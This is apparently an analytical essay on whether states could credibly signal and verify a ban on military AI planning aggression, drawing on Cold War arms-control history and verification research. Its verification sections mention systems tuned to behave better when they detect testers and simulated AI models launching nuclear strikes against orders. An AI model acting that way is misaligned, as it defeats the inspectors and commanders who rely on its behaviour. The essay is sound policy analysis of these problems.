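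In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side admitted the other's inspectors. Kydd applied his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev's strategy and, in his 2005 book, called the treaty the first important costly signal that Moscow wanted only security. Critics of the treaty objected that it left the Soviet army, the largest in Europe, untouched.

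Gorbachev answered those critics at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 by announcing that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) reports that the cuts were 20 per cent larger than the most that Western governments had demanded in years of talks. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted this a week earlier. His office had struggled to get a hearing for a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000.

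| Date | Soviet step | How American leaders read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1985 | Halt to nuclear tests | Propaganda |
| 1986–88 | Release of dissidents, more exit visas, freer speech | Early evidence, for Secretary of State George Shultz among others, that the system was changing |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a partner; critics pointed to the Soviet army |
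| Early 1988 | Agreement to leave Afghanistan | Added to Reagan's trust in Gorbachev, but his officials still urged caution |
| December 1988 | Cut of 500,000 troops | Sincere, but perhaps temporary |

Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush reacted differently to Gorbachev's speech. When they met him in New York that day, Reagan told him that the United States supported his reforms, while Bush said he needed time to review policy. In January 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance and had chosen a peace offensive as the best way to do it.

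In his directive on Soviet policy, signed in September 1989, Bush said he would be convinced by changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could not reverse without great economic and political harm. In October American intelligence confirmed that the promised withdrawals were under way and would seriously weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, but added that most of them made military sense anyway. Bowen finds that Bush began to change his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen, and Gorbachev had given stronger evidence of his intentions than any speech by letting communist governments collapse without sending in troops.

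### Did anyone come to trust anyone?

Kydd's account fits the order of events. The test moratorium, which was easy to announce and reverse, persuaded almost nobody, while steps that gave up weapons or territory persuaded more people. The sceptical chapter *The End of the Cold War* also draws on the American and Soviet records, but concludes that the two governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions throughout, even after the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts. In its account, mistrust kept the security competition going, and the Soviet Union stopped competing only because it could no longer afford to.

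Part of this dispute is about how much belief counts as reassurance. Suppose an American official in 1985 saw a 5% chance that the Soviet Union was benign, and four years of signals raised this to 40%. Kydd could point to the large change, while a sceptic could reply that the official still thought the Soviet Union was probably hostile. For an arms race, what matters is whether the change was enough to alter policy, which depended on the policy. The change in American beliefs was enough for Reagan to sign and defend the INF Treaty, but not enough for Bush to relax in 1989.

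The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner credits the treaty to the personal trust that Reagan and Gorbachev had built after a rough start. If he is right, trust was a cause of the costly signal as well as a result. Soviet economic weakness may also have been a cause. American officials who thought that Moscow was cutting its army to save money had no need to infer peaceful motives. This was reasonable, because a hostile government with an ailing economy might also have cut its forces, then rebuilt them once it recovered.

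### A signal can be believed and still change little

To explain why some signals succeed, Bowen argues that foreign officials look for evidence that the leader sending them has risked his own political position, for instance by acting against the interests of his own generals. He judges that American officials correctly read five of nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington between the 1950s and the 1980s and misread the other four.

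One of the five was a troop cut that Nikita Khrushchev announced in January 1960. He proposed to remove 1.2 million men, about a third of the armed forces, including 250,000 officers. He had hardly consulted the military, and some of its leaders were angry. Washington had dismissed earlier, smaller cuts. When the Soviet Union withdrew troops from Germany and Hungary in 1958, for example, American officials wondered whether it was taking credit for removing units it had sent in during the 1956 unrest.

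The 1960 Soviet troop cut was too large and too public to explain away. CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the cut seemed to exclude general war as a deliberate Soviet policy. He noted that it would leave the Soviet Union with about 2.4 million troops, below the 2.5 million that one official study had set as a minimum for the United States.

Washington made no gesture to match Khrushchev's troop cuts, and discussion soon returned to Soviet missiles and the lack of inspections. Khrushchev himself had said that missiles would take over the army's work, so he was cutting forces that Americans were beginning to fear less and leaving out the missiles, which they feared more. Eisenhower worried that there might be one lie among twelve truths. The United States kept sending spy planes over Soviet territory, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, shortly before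 a Paris summit that then collapsed. In 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev suspended the troop cuts.

An anti-aggression constraint could have the same result. If a government constrained the AI systems that plan land invasions, but its rival had come to fear mainly its cyber weapons, the rival might accept that the constraint was real and still arm as fast as before.

In 1988, many American officials accepted that Gorbachev was sincere, partly because his troop cuts angered the Soviet army, but they worried that he would not last. He had told the Soviet leadership his broad plan but not the numbers, and his advisers remembered what had happened to Khrushchev's reforms. The army's anger also made a coup more likely, and the CIA warned in an April 1989 assessment that domestic crises could bring reversals. The worry was reasonable, since hardliners did try to overthrow him in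 August 1991, though they failed.

Bowen's theory therefore implies a difficulty for any leader who wants to constrain military AI. Imposing the constraint over the generals' objections would be good evidence that the leader meant it, but rivals would then wonder how long the leader could hold out against the generals. If the generals supported the constraint, it would be more likely to last, but rivals might suspect that it required no sacrifice.

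### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Bowen's study opens with an exchange from March 1972, in which President Nixon's chief arms negotiator reported that the Soviet delegation was working more reasonable hours and drinking less, and Nixon asked about the drinking. An aggressive government could easily have told its diplomats to stay sober, so the observation was weak evidence by the standards of signalling theory, but it was vivid and easy to grasp.

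Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, calls this pattern selective attention. She used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how officials judged an adversary in three periods: the Carter administration as détente with the Soviet Union collapsed, the Reagan administration at the end of the Cold War, and Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She tested her thesis against two other theories, that observers judge intentions mainly from an adversary's military capabilities or mainly from its costly actions. She found mixed support for both and strong support for selective attention.

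Individual leaders base their judgements on their own theories and expectations. Yarhi-Milo finds that they sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid information, such as a personal impression of the other leader. Intelligence organisations, by contrast, tend to concentrate on the weapons they are responsible for tracking. In a *Q&A* interview (Debenedetti 2016), she said that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports. Reagan's change of mind fits this pattern, as it came after repeated meetings with Gorbachev. Bush's doubts fit it too, since he thought Reagan had become too accommodating because he liked Gorbachev.

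Rivals may not notice a constraint built into software. An intelligence service that counts missiles and warships has nothing new to count when another government retrains a planning system, and a president may never read the system's test results. To reach both, a government might need a physical change that analysts can observe and a public act that leaders remember, such as opening a command centre to a visiting head of state. But an aggressive government can arrange a memorable visit as easily as a peaceful government can, so the most noticeable signals are often the least informative about a government's intentions.

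### Reform at home as a signal abroad

Roseanne McManus, a political scientist at Penn State, and her coauthors argue that a government's domestic choices often build trust between rivals better than arms cuts do. Domestic policies can indicate a state's intentions without letting its rival exploit it, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. Their example is Gorbachev, who let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in 1986. The number of exit visas for Soviet Jews also rose from about 1,000 that year to 80,000 in 1988. These reforms began before the INF Treaty, and Shultz and the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, both said the reforms affected opinion in Washington.

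The underlying idea, called payoff independence, addresses the weakest point of Kydd's game, which is that few first steps work when distrust is deep. Releasing a prisoner or easing censorship is less dangerous because most of the gains and losses occur at home, whatever the rival does.

Their formula can be applied to the payoffs used earlier. Suppose half of each round-one payoff is fixed at what the state would get from a cooperative partner, the other half depends on what the partner does, and the partner defects.

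- A benign state that cooperates gets half of 2 and half of −1, which is 0.5.
- A benign state that defects gets half of 1 and half of 0, which is also 0.5.

The benign state loses nothing by cooperating even with a hostile partner, and it gains 1 if the partner cooperates. A hostile state still gives up 1 either way. The size of the first step, α, therefore has no upper limit, and its lower limit stays at 2t, where t is the level of trust. When trust is 0.1, any α of 0.2 or more separates benign states from hostile ones, whereas Kydd's game allows only 0.20 to 0.25. This would explain why Gorbachev could begin with sweeping changes at home while the two sides were still negotiating over missiles.

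The result depends on hostile governments disliking the reform. McManus and her coauthors say that a moderate correlation between domestic and foreign preferences is enough, and they admit that the correlation varies with the context. In South Korea in 1961, repression reassured Washington. American intelligence had suspected that Park Chung-hee, the leader of a military coup, might be a communist agent, but his crackdown on communists and his economic programme won over the American embassy within months. Liberal reform can also make a hostile government look friendly. A hostile Soviet leader might also have wanted a more efficient economy, and Bush feared that American policy was helping the Soviet Union grow stronger.

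The value of an anti-aggression constraint would depend less on rivals' actions if the constraint was also useful at home. A legislature that feared a coup, for example, might want military AI to refuse unlawful orders whatever its rivals did. Foreign officials could then infer something about the government's intentions from its willingness to limit its own power, although a government that feared its generals might accept such limits and still want to invade its neighbours.

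### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He later extended the ban to toxins. The Soviet Union seemed to respond in kind when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned developing or possessing such weapons but had no inspection system. Soon afterwards the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly worked on biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

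Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. If so, the renunciation failed because the Soviets thought it was a lie, and their aggressive response came from fear as well as ambition. This limited evidence on Soviet thinking suggests that the case supports the deterrence model less than it can appear to.

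The Americans may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat who worked on arms control in those years, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret weapons programme. Historians disagree about how much effect this had. The Soviet Union had already worked on biological weapons for decades before 1969, so the false reports did not start its programme.

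Other Soviet motives had little to do with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new techniques of genetic engineering had military uses, which brought scientists money and laboratories. A treaty that restrained other countries also made a secret arsenal more valuable. The same Soviet official could have distrusted the Americans, wanted the funds and welcomed the advantage.

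Nixon's gesture was also a poor signal by the standards of Kydd's theory, because an aggressive United States might have made the same choice. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons when the country could retaliate with nuclear ones, and they wanted to discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also allowed defensive research to continue, which added to the doubt because scientists who develop vaccines and detectors handle the same microbes as scientists who develop weapons. An AI constraint that allows defensive planning would leave a rival similarly unsure what the permitted work involved.

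In the same episode, the West also misread the Soviet Union. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. For years, a government that honoured the treaty could not be sure that its rival was breaking it.

### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

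When China tested its first nuclear bomb, on 16 October 1964, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise ever since. Of all the pledges states have made about weapons, this is the closest to an anti-aggression constraint, because it allows China to build nuclear weapons and retaliate with them but not to start a nuclear exchange. The pledge doesn't rule out a conventional attack, so even complete trust in it would not reassure Taiwan about an invasion.

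Many American officials give little weight to China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2020 that he could drive a truck through the policy. One reason is that China's leaders could abandon the pledge within minutes, and nobody could check beforehand whether they meant to. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982. Warsaw Pact documents found in East German archives after the Cold War described plans to use nuclear weapons early in a European war, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

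Officials are also unsure what counts as first use. Chinese military writers have discussed whether China's no-first-use promise would still hold if an American conventional strike destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional ones. Beijing said he was expressing a personal view, but American planners still had reason to think that some Chinese officers saw exceptions to the promise.

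For decades, China's nuclear forces were better evidence of its intentions than its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China kept a small arsenal, probably a couple of hundred warheads, and is believed to have stored most of them apart from its missiles. Such a force is badly suited to a surprise attack but makes sense for a country that plans only to retaliate. Many specialists on China therefore took the pledge seriously as a guide to its planning, even when officials in Washington did not.

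China's small arsenal used to make its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first more believable, but that arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024, up from a little over 200 in 2020, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found three large new fields of missile silos. China could have built them out of fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons would destroy a smaller force, but a hostile China would want them too. Although the pledge hasn't changed, the buildup has led American officials to rely on it even less.

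This fits Yoder's warning about the early restraint of rising states. American officials may also be influenced by their own government's policy. Successive administrations have considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first and declined, partly because allies such as Japan rely on the threat of first use. Officials who think their own government could not responsibly make such a promise may find it hard to believe that another government would keep it in a losing war.

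### Firmness and reciprocity in crises

The cases so far involve slow signalling over years. Two statistical studies looked at how states behave during a crisis, and both support a middle course between threatening a rival and giving way to it.

Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) covers 58 attempts to protect another country from an attack that already seemed likely. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender matched the attacker's military moves without going far beyond them, and was firm in negotiation but somewhat willing to compromise. It was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker, as the deterrence model predicts, or had refused to compromise in one, which is closer to the spiral model.

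Russell Leng's *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993) examines 40 crises and classifies each government's strategy. Governments that bullied answered every refusal with a harsher threat. Governments that reciprocated met threats with threats and concessions with concessions, and sometimes made the first offer. Bullying often ended in war, while yielding tended to end in diplomatic defeat. Reciprocating gave governments their best chance of avoiding both.

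Schelling's point that a threat needs a believable promise of restraint helps explain these results. A target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give way. Rivals believe a bully's threats but not its promises of restraint, and they doubt the threats of a government that yields too readily, even though they believe its promises.

Under an anti-aggression constraint, as under a reciprocal strategy, a state promises not to attack first but can still threaten to retaliate. But reciprocity also requires judging how much force matches the other side's move, and a rule about who started a war does not settle that. A system could obey the ban on aggression and still recommend such a large response to a border skirmish that the other government saw it as bullying.

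### What the cases cannot prove

These crises all began after one government had decided to challenge another, so the data omit every case in which restraint calmed a rival before that point. Suppose 100 governments limit their arms, 90 of their rivals relax, and the other ten start crises, eight of which end badly. A scholar who studied only the crises would find that restraint failed 80% of the time, although it worked in 92 of the 100 cases. Studies can also overstate how well restraint works if governments restrain themselves only towards rivals they already think harmless.

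Cause and effect are also hard to separate within a crisis. A government can return concessions only if its opponent offers some, so even a flexible defender may look unyielding against a determined attacker. Some of the success that Huth and Leng found for reciprocity may therefore be due to opponents' willingness to settle. Political scientists have also argued over which of Huth's cases were attempts at deterrence, since deciding this requires knowing whether the supposed attacker meant to attack.

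The longer histories are biased toward famous cases. Scholars return to Gorbachev because the Cold War ended and to 1969 because the Soviets cheated. All nine of Bowen's cases involve Soviet signals and American readers, so they are weak evidence of how Moscow or Beijing would read restraint by Washington. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because policymakers misjudge each other's motives. To show that this happened in 1960, a historian would have to know that Khrushchev's aims were compatible with Eisenhower's, which is hard to maintain given Khrushchev's later decision to put missiles in Cuba.

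Officials' statements about a rival are also imperfect evidence of what they believed. Scowcroft's public doubts in January 1989 could have been partly meant to extract further concessions from Gorbachev. Bush's directive is better evidence because he signed it in private, and it expressed much the same caution. Historians have far fewer such documents from the Soviet side. Records of the decisions that created Biopreparat remain largely closed, so the claim that Moscow thought Nixon was lying rests heavily on the memoir of a man who joined the programme several years after Nixon's announcement.

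## Whether a rival could check the constraint

The ban on biological weapons came without inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union to hide Biopreparat from the West. An anti-aggression constraint would be harder still to see, because a computer that refuses to plan an invasion looks exactly like one that doesn't. A careful rival would want to confirm four things before it relaxed:

- The AI system that the state has declared refuses to help with aggression.
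- Nobody has altered that system since inspectors tested it.
- The state has no undeclared system that lacks the limit.
- Human forces and later AI systems will not do what the declared system refuses to do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six ways for one state to check whether another is following rules on AI. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

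| What the rival must confirm | Proposed check | How ready it was in 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The declared system refuses | Confidential tests; study of the model's inner workings | Tests exist but miss a lot; methods for reading a model's workings are immature |
| Nobody has altered it | Chip security features; devices on the links between chips | Some chip features are common; versions that could withstand a hostile government still need development |
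| No undeclared system exists | Accounting for what chips do; whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | The methods that rely on people could start soon; sensors need work; small systems mostly escape |
| Later systems and human forces will not do it instead | Oversight of large training runs; satellites and spies to watch troops | Watching troops is long established; oversight of training is not |

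A state that meant to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues reason that its overall chance of being caught is roughly the chance on the route that is easiest to hide. If inspectors would catch 90% of states that tampered with the declared system but only 40% of those that built a secret one, a cheating state's overall chance of being caught would be about 40%, and a better test of the declared system would not raise it.

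### Testing the declared system

Nuclear inspectors have had an easier job than a rival would have in checking an AI's constraint. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Experts from both countries could agree on what a reading meant. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers in interpretability try to work out what is happening inside a model, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

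Inspectors would therefore have to give the system forbidden orders and see how often it obeyed, since trained refusals sometimes fail. Suppose the system wrongly helps with one aggressive request in a hundred. Inspectors who made 300 separate requests would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But an officer who wanted an invasion plan could also ask 300 times, with the same chance of getting one. To rule out a failure rate as high as one in ten thousand with 95% confidence, the inspectors would need about 30,000 requests without a failure. Any failure they found could be deliberate or accidental, because even an honest government cannot make its system perfect.

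The owner could also cheat on the test. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers, for instance by the wording of their questions or their network address, and make the system behave better for them. Inspectors would need access to the copy that the armed forces actually use, with the kind of information it receives in service. They would also need to check what it does unprompted. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI models took catastrophic actions that nobody had requested, and in some runs launched nuclear strikes against orders.

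Even a perfect test would require the states to agree on which answers are correct. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that a model meets a technical rule from writing a rule that achieves its purpose, and they leave the second problem open. Their one example of a military limit is a restriction on the weapons data used to train a model. Such a restriction would be simpler to check than a refusal, but it would make the system worse at defence as well as attack.

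### Whether anyone has altered it

A clean test result shows only how the system behaved on the day of the test. The owner could remove the trained refusals the next day, so Patell and Guest conclude that the United States might have to show rivals that nobody has changed a model since it passed. Inspectors can seal a missile's casing, and the closest equivalent for software is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file, which changes if any part of the file does. Inspectors could keep the fingerprint of the model they tested and require the computers that run it to produce daily proof that the fingerprint still matches.

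The proof would come from a machine that belongs to the state being inspected. Baker and colleagues would rely on two chip features that companies already use against hackers: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which shields a program from the rest of the machine. That state could spend years attacking these features in its own laboratories. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Who makes the chip matters too, because Beijing would hardly trust a security feature designed in California to give accurate reports on American systems, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one.

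Separate devices attached to the links between chips avoid part of this problem, because both governments could vet them and fit some versions to existing equipment. The devices would copy the data passing between chips and check it for computing work the owner had not declared. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips.

Retraining a system to drop its refusals takes little computing, so power meters would not detect it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip features and link devices might still guard against such retraining, because a state could encrypt its model so that only monitored chips could open it. No usable copy could then leave the monitored machines. This would be the best available safeguard against removing the refusals, but it protects only a model that was encrypted from the start, since a state could keep any unencrypted copy it had saved earlier.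 The scheme also suits data centres better than warships or field headquarters, which no government would open to regular visits.

### Looking for systems that nobody declared

Patell and Guest cite Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, on how hard it is to verify a negative claim about AI. Showing that no other systems exist is harder than pointing to one that does, because it requires accounting for everywhere the others could be.

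In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors first account for all the work done in known data centres, then look for hidden ones. The owner of a known data centre declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors check the declaration by re-running samples of the work on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, and compare the declared total with what the power meters imply. Any gap might be secret work. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, a centre with 10,000 chips could conceal the work of 500. That would be too few to train a leading model, which already took approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, but it could be plenty to run a stolen or altered copy of an existing one.

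Whistleblowers have the same weakness, because they are less likely to expose a secret that few people know. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is over 99% with 500 people but about 5% with five. Building a secret data centre takes many builders, electricians and engineers, but a handful of people could retrain a model.

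Even the larger figure seems too optimistic, since Biopreparat's tens of thousands of employees kept its scale hidden for so long. Employees who fear the same police and can't easily travel don't decide independently whether to speak. Baker and colleagues judge that schemes to protect whistleblowers from their own state would be simple to set up but uncertain in effect. An American violation would be more likely to reach the newspapers than a Chinese one, so the same whistleblower programme would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

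### Later systems and human forces

New AI systems are in one way the easiest part of the problem, because training a leading model is the kind of large project that Baker and colleagues want to monitor. Two governments could agree not to put any model above a certain size into military service until it passed the refusal tests. An inspector who could follow all large training runs would know when to expect a successor.

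But the threshold would have to rise over time. Baker and colleagues avoid defining a large project by today's chips, because ordinary consumer machines may in some years have computing power that only industry can afford now. They suggest that, as the leading projects grow, it may be practical to monitor only those far above the threshold they propose. Planning an invasion does not get harder as these projects grow, so a model too small to be monitored in 2030 might draft a landing timetable as well as the best system of 2026, and the agreement would not cover it.

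Inspecting computers cannot show what human officers will do. A general staff can plan an invasion with maps and telephones, and the constraint is not meant to stop that. It can only remove whatever AI would have added. Rivals would have to watch the forces themselves, which they can do by satellite without permission. Surveillance can show a rival that an attack without AI is possible, and often that one is being prepared. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commercial satellites photographed the troops gathering near the border, yet several European governments still doubted that Putin would attack.

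### Why proof can be dangerous

Inspectors who could look anywhere would settle most of these doubts. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that such inspections would settle more than a signal could. If a state sees cheating as soon as it starts and can respond in time, it doesn't need to trust its rival, and it doesn't matter whether the rival is benign or hostile. This leaves the question of why states so seldom allow such inspections.

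Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who checks that a base has no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable agreement must let inspectors see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their state gains a military advantage worth breaking the agreement for. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring strict enough to verify compliance can also threaten the security of the state being monitored. It traces this trade-off through three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany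 stayed weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The powers did limit the construction of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's consent. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Their mathematical model shows how good the watching has to be. A state that cheats pays a cost and has some chance, in each period, of completing its new weapons before the other side reacts. If the other side finds out, it withdraws the rewards of the agreement. Suppose that the cost is 1, that completing the weapons would be worth 60 to the cheat, and that the agreement's rewards are worth 20. Leaving aside the small discount on future gains, the state will comply if

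(chance of finishing + chance of being caught before finishing) × 20 ≥ chance of finishing × 60 − 1

| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period | Lowest detection rate that deters it |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 40% | No rate is high enough |

If spies and satellites can detect violations at the necessary rate, the two states can have an agreement without inspections. If not, they need inspectors and have to face the trade-off that inspections bring.

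Coe and Vaynman assume that cheating is unlikely to succeed in any one period, which is reasonable for warships that take years to build. A refusal that engineers can remove quickly belongs near the bottom of the table, where detection comes too late to matter. The chance of success in one period is lower for a land invasion, since an army still has to assemble after a computer has planned its route. A cyberattack may involve no such delay. A hardware lock that took months to replace would move the constraint back up the table, so it would help a rival even if it didn't make cheating easier to detect.

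An agreement also has to be safe for the state being inspected, and ensuring that would be a serious problem with military AI. Inspectors who studied an air-defence system closely enough to be sure what it would refuse to do would probably also learn which incoming missiles it misses.

### Whether AI eases the trade-off

Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* is more hopeful than the record suggests. According to the New Books Network's summary, it argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible between enemies. Earlier models showed that changes of government weaken a signal, but on Vaynman's account they may also make inspections possible. New technology could make inspections easier or rule them out.

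*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) judges any new monitoring technology by three tests: whether states can use it from outside without permission, whether they can prove what information it does and doesn't collect, and whether it helps cheaters hide. AI does well on the first test. Satellites produce more pictures than analysts can look at, and AI that sorts them could track mobile missiles or spot a new factory.

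Inspectors would struggle to prove to a host country what an AI tool collects. The host can choose where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are, though it cannot stop a human inspector from looking around. It cannot tell what AI software will infer from details that look harmless, and the inspectors will not explain the software because it is secret too. AI also helps cheating states fake satellite images, or disguise a tank so that an image-recognition program classifies it as a delivery truck. The 2021 article concludes that, overall, AI makes agreements less likely. Its examples come from an earlier generation of software, and both image analysis and fakes have improved since then.

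That assessment concerns AI as an inspector's tool. The stakes are higher when inspectors examine an AI system itself, because they might copy the whole model, which they could not do with a missile. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose team wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, describes the ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. It adds that a method suitable for road-traffic data may be useless for a secret like the Coca-Cola formula.

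Software has one advantage over missiles here because a sealed computer can examine it. Both governments would build and guard the machine, load the model and the tests, and let out only a pass or a fail. Nuclear engineers have worked on similar devices, called information barriers, which confirm facts about a warhead without showing its design. Harack (2026) claims in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. This requires small trusted clusters, which Baker and colleagues list among the things that still have to be built.

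A sealed computer protects the model's weights, but test results can still reveal how the model behaves. Suppose inspectors put a thousand border incidents to an air-defence system and learn only whether it treated each one as an attack. Those thousand yes-or-no answers would show them roughly how far an intruder can go before the system responds. The same information that proves the limit works would show an enemy how to stay just under it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls the trade-off "immutable" in such cases, because no technique can separate the information an inspector needs from the information an attacker wants.

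AI's civilian uses also complicate inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb a technology's military uses without limiting its valuable civilian ones. If a state's generals and hospitals run the same model in the same data centre, inspectors looking for invasion plans will be in a building that also holds medical records and trade secrets. AI therefore seems likely to ease the trade-off for limits on things a satellite can see, and to worsen it for a limit on how software behaves.

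### Weapons that fire only in answer to an attack

Some designers would rather put the limit in the weapon than in the planner. Patell and Guest take the idea of active shields from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 1987 that defence had traditionally needed weapons that were also useful for attack. A weapon that could sense its circumstances might avoid this problem. Its sensors would gather evidence, such as radar tracks, explosions and reports from bases. The weapon would stay locked until software decided that the evidence met an agreed definition of attack, whatever its commanders had ordered before.

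A rival would have to be confident that the owner could not remove the lock or build replacement weapons without one. It would also have to believe that the software was hard to fool, and the owner would have the first opportunity to fool it. On 31 August 1939, German agents staged a fake Polish raid on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Germany invaded Poland the next day. A government with active shields could also fake an attack by feeding invented radar tracks to its own sensors, which it can access.

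A government that wanted a war might not need to fake evidence of an attack, because it could keep its forces ready and wait for a false alarm to unlock its weapons. Suppose a shield checks for an attack once a day and gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31%. Engineers could make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence, but the weapons would then stay locked for longer in a real attack.

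An enemy could exploit that delay, for instance by attacking in steps that each fall short of the definition of attack. Patell and Guest also argue that the two governments would have to negotiate that definition before anyone builds a shield, and that each has a reason to push for a test it privately knows how to cheat.

A partial remedy would be for the AI to rely on sensors that neither side controls. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a worldwide network that detects explosions through the ground, sea and air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles, and its members know how the instruments work. A defensive AI that acted only after such a network reported a nuclear explosion would be hard for its owner to trick, but it would be useless against a conventional invasion.

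In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed a related idea, an "ethical governor" that would compare an armed robot's intended action with a list of rules before allowing it. Later writers suggested using such a governor to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war but noted that several technical problems remained. Patell and Guest think the main problem is turning a principle into signals that a machine can read.

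### Why a line on a map is easier to check

A geographic limit depends on where a weapon is rather than on whether its country has been attacked. Patell and Guest's example is an American Minuteman III, an intercontinental nuclear missile, that would disable itself on crossing into a rival's airspace. Staging a border incident would not get around the limit, because the missile would still disable itself when it entered that airspace.

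Negotiators would have less to argue about, and inspectors less to examine. Inspectors would need to check the map stored in the weapon, the instrument that finds its position and the lock that connects them. They could also pick weapons at random and simulate a flight across the line. They would learn a good deal from a few dozen of these trials, whereas no number of trials of an AI that refuses aggression could cover every way a war might begin.

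Deception would still be possible. An enemy could broadcast false navigation signals so that a defending missile calculated it was across the border and shut down over its own country. The owner could load a false starting position. Both problems are narrower than recognising aggression, and engineers have long experience with them.

A geographic lock would still apply when its owner has been attacked and wants to strike back. A missile that can't enter a rival's airspace can't destroy the launchers firing from there. A nuclear-armed state would never put such a lock on the weapons it keeps for retaliation, so its rival would still fear those weapons. The two governments would also have to agree on the map, and they would disagree about Taiwan, as they do when defining aggression. A geographic limit would also do little to constrain a cyber weapon or a planning system that never leaves its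 headquarters.

A state can therefore choose a limit that matches what it means to promise but that rivals can hardly check, or a cruder one that they can check. It could also use both, by putting geographic locks on shorter-range weapons near a disputed frontier and training its planning software to refuse aggression. The rival could then at least inspect the locks without relying on anyone's account of who was to blame.

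### What an imperfect check is worth

None of these methods could prove that a state had kept its constraint, but a rival deciding whether to start a war does not need proof. In Patell and Guest's game, with the illustrative numbers used earlier, a rival that thought a decisive advantage was 30% likely would wait if it thought the chance of aggression was a third or less.

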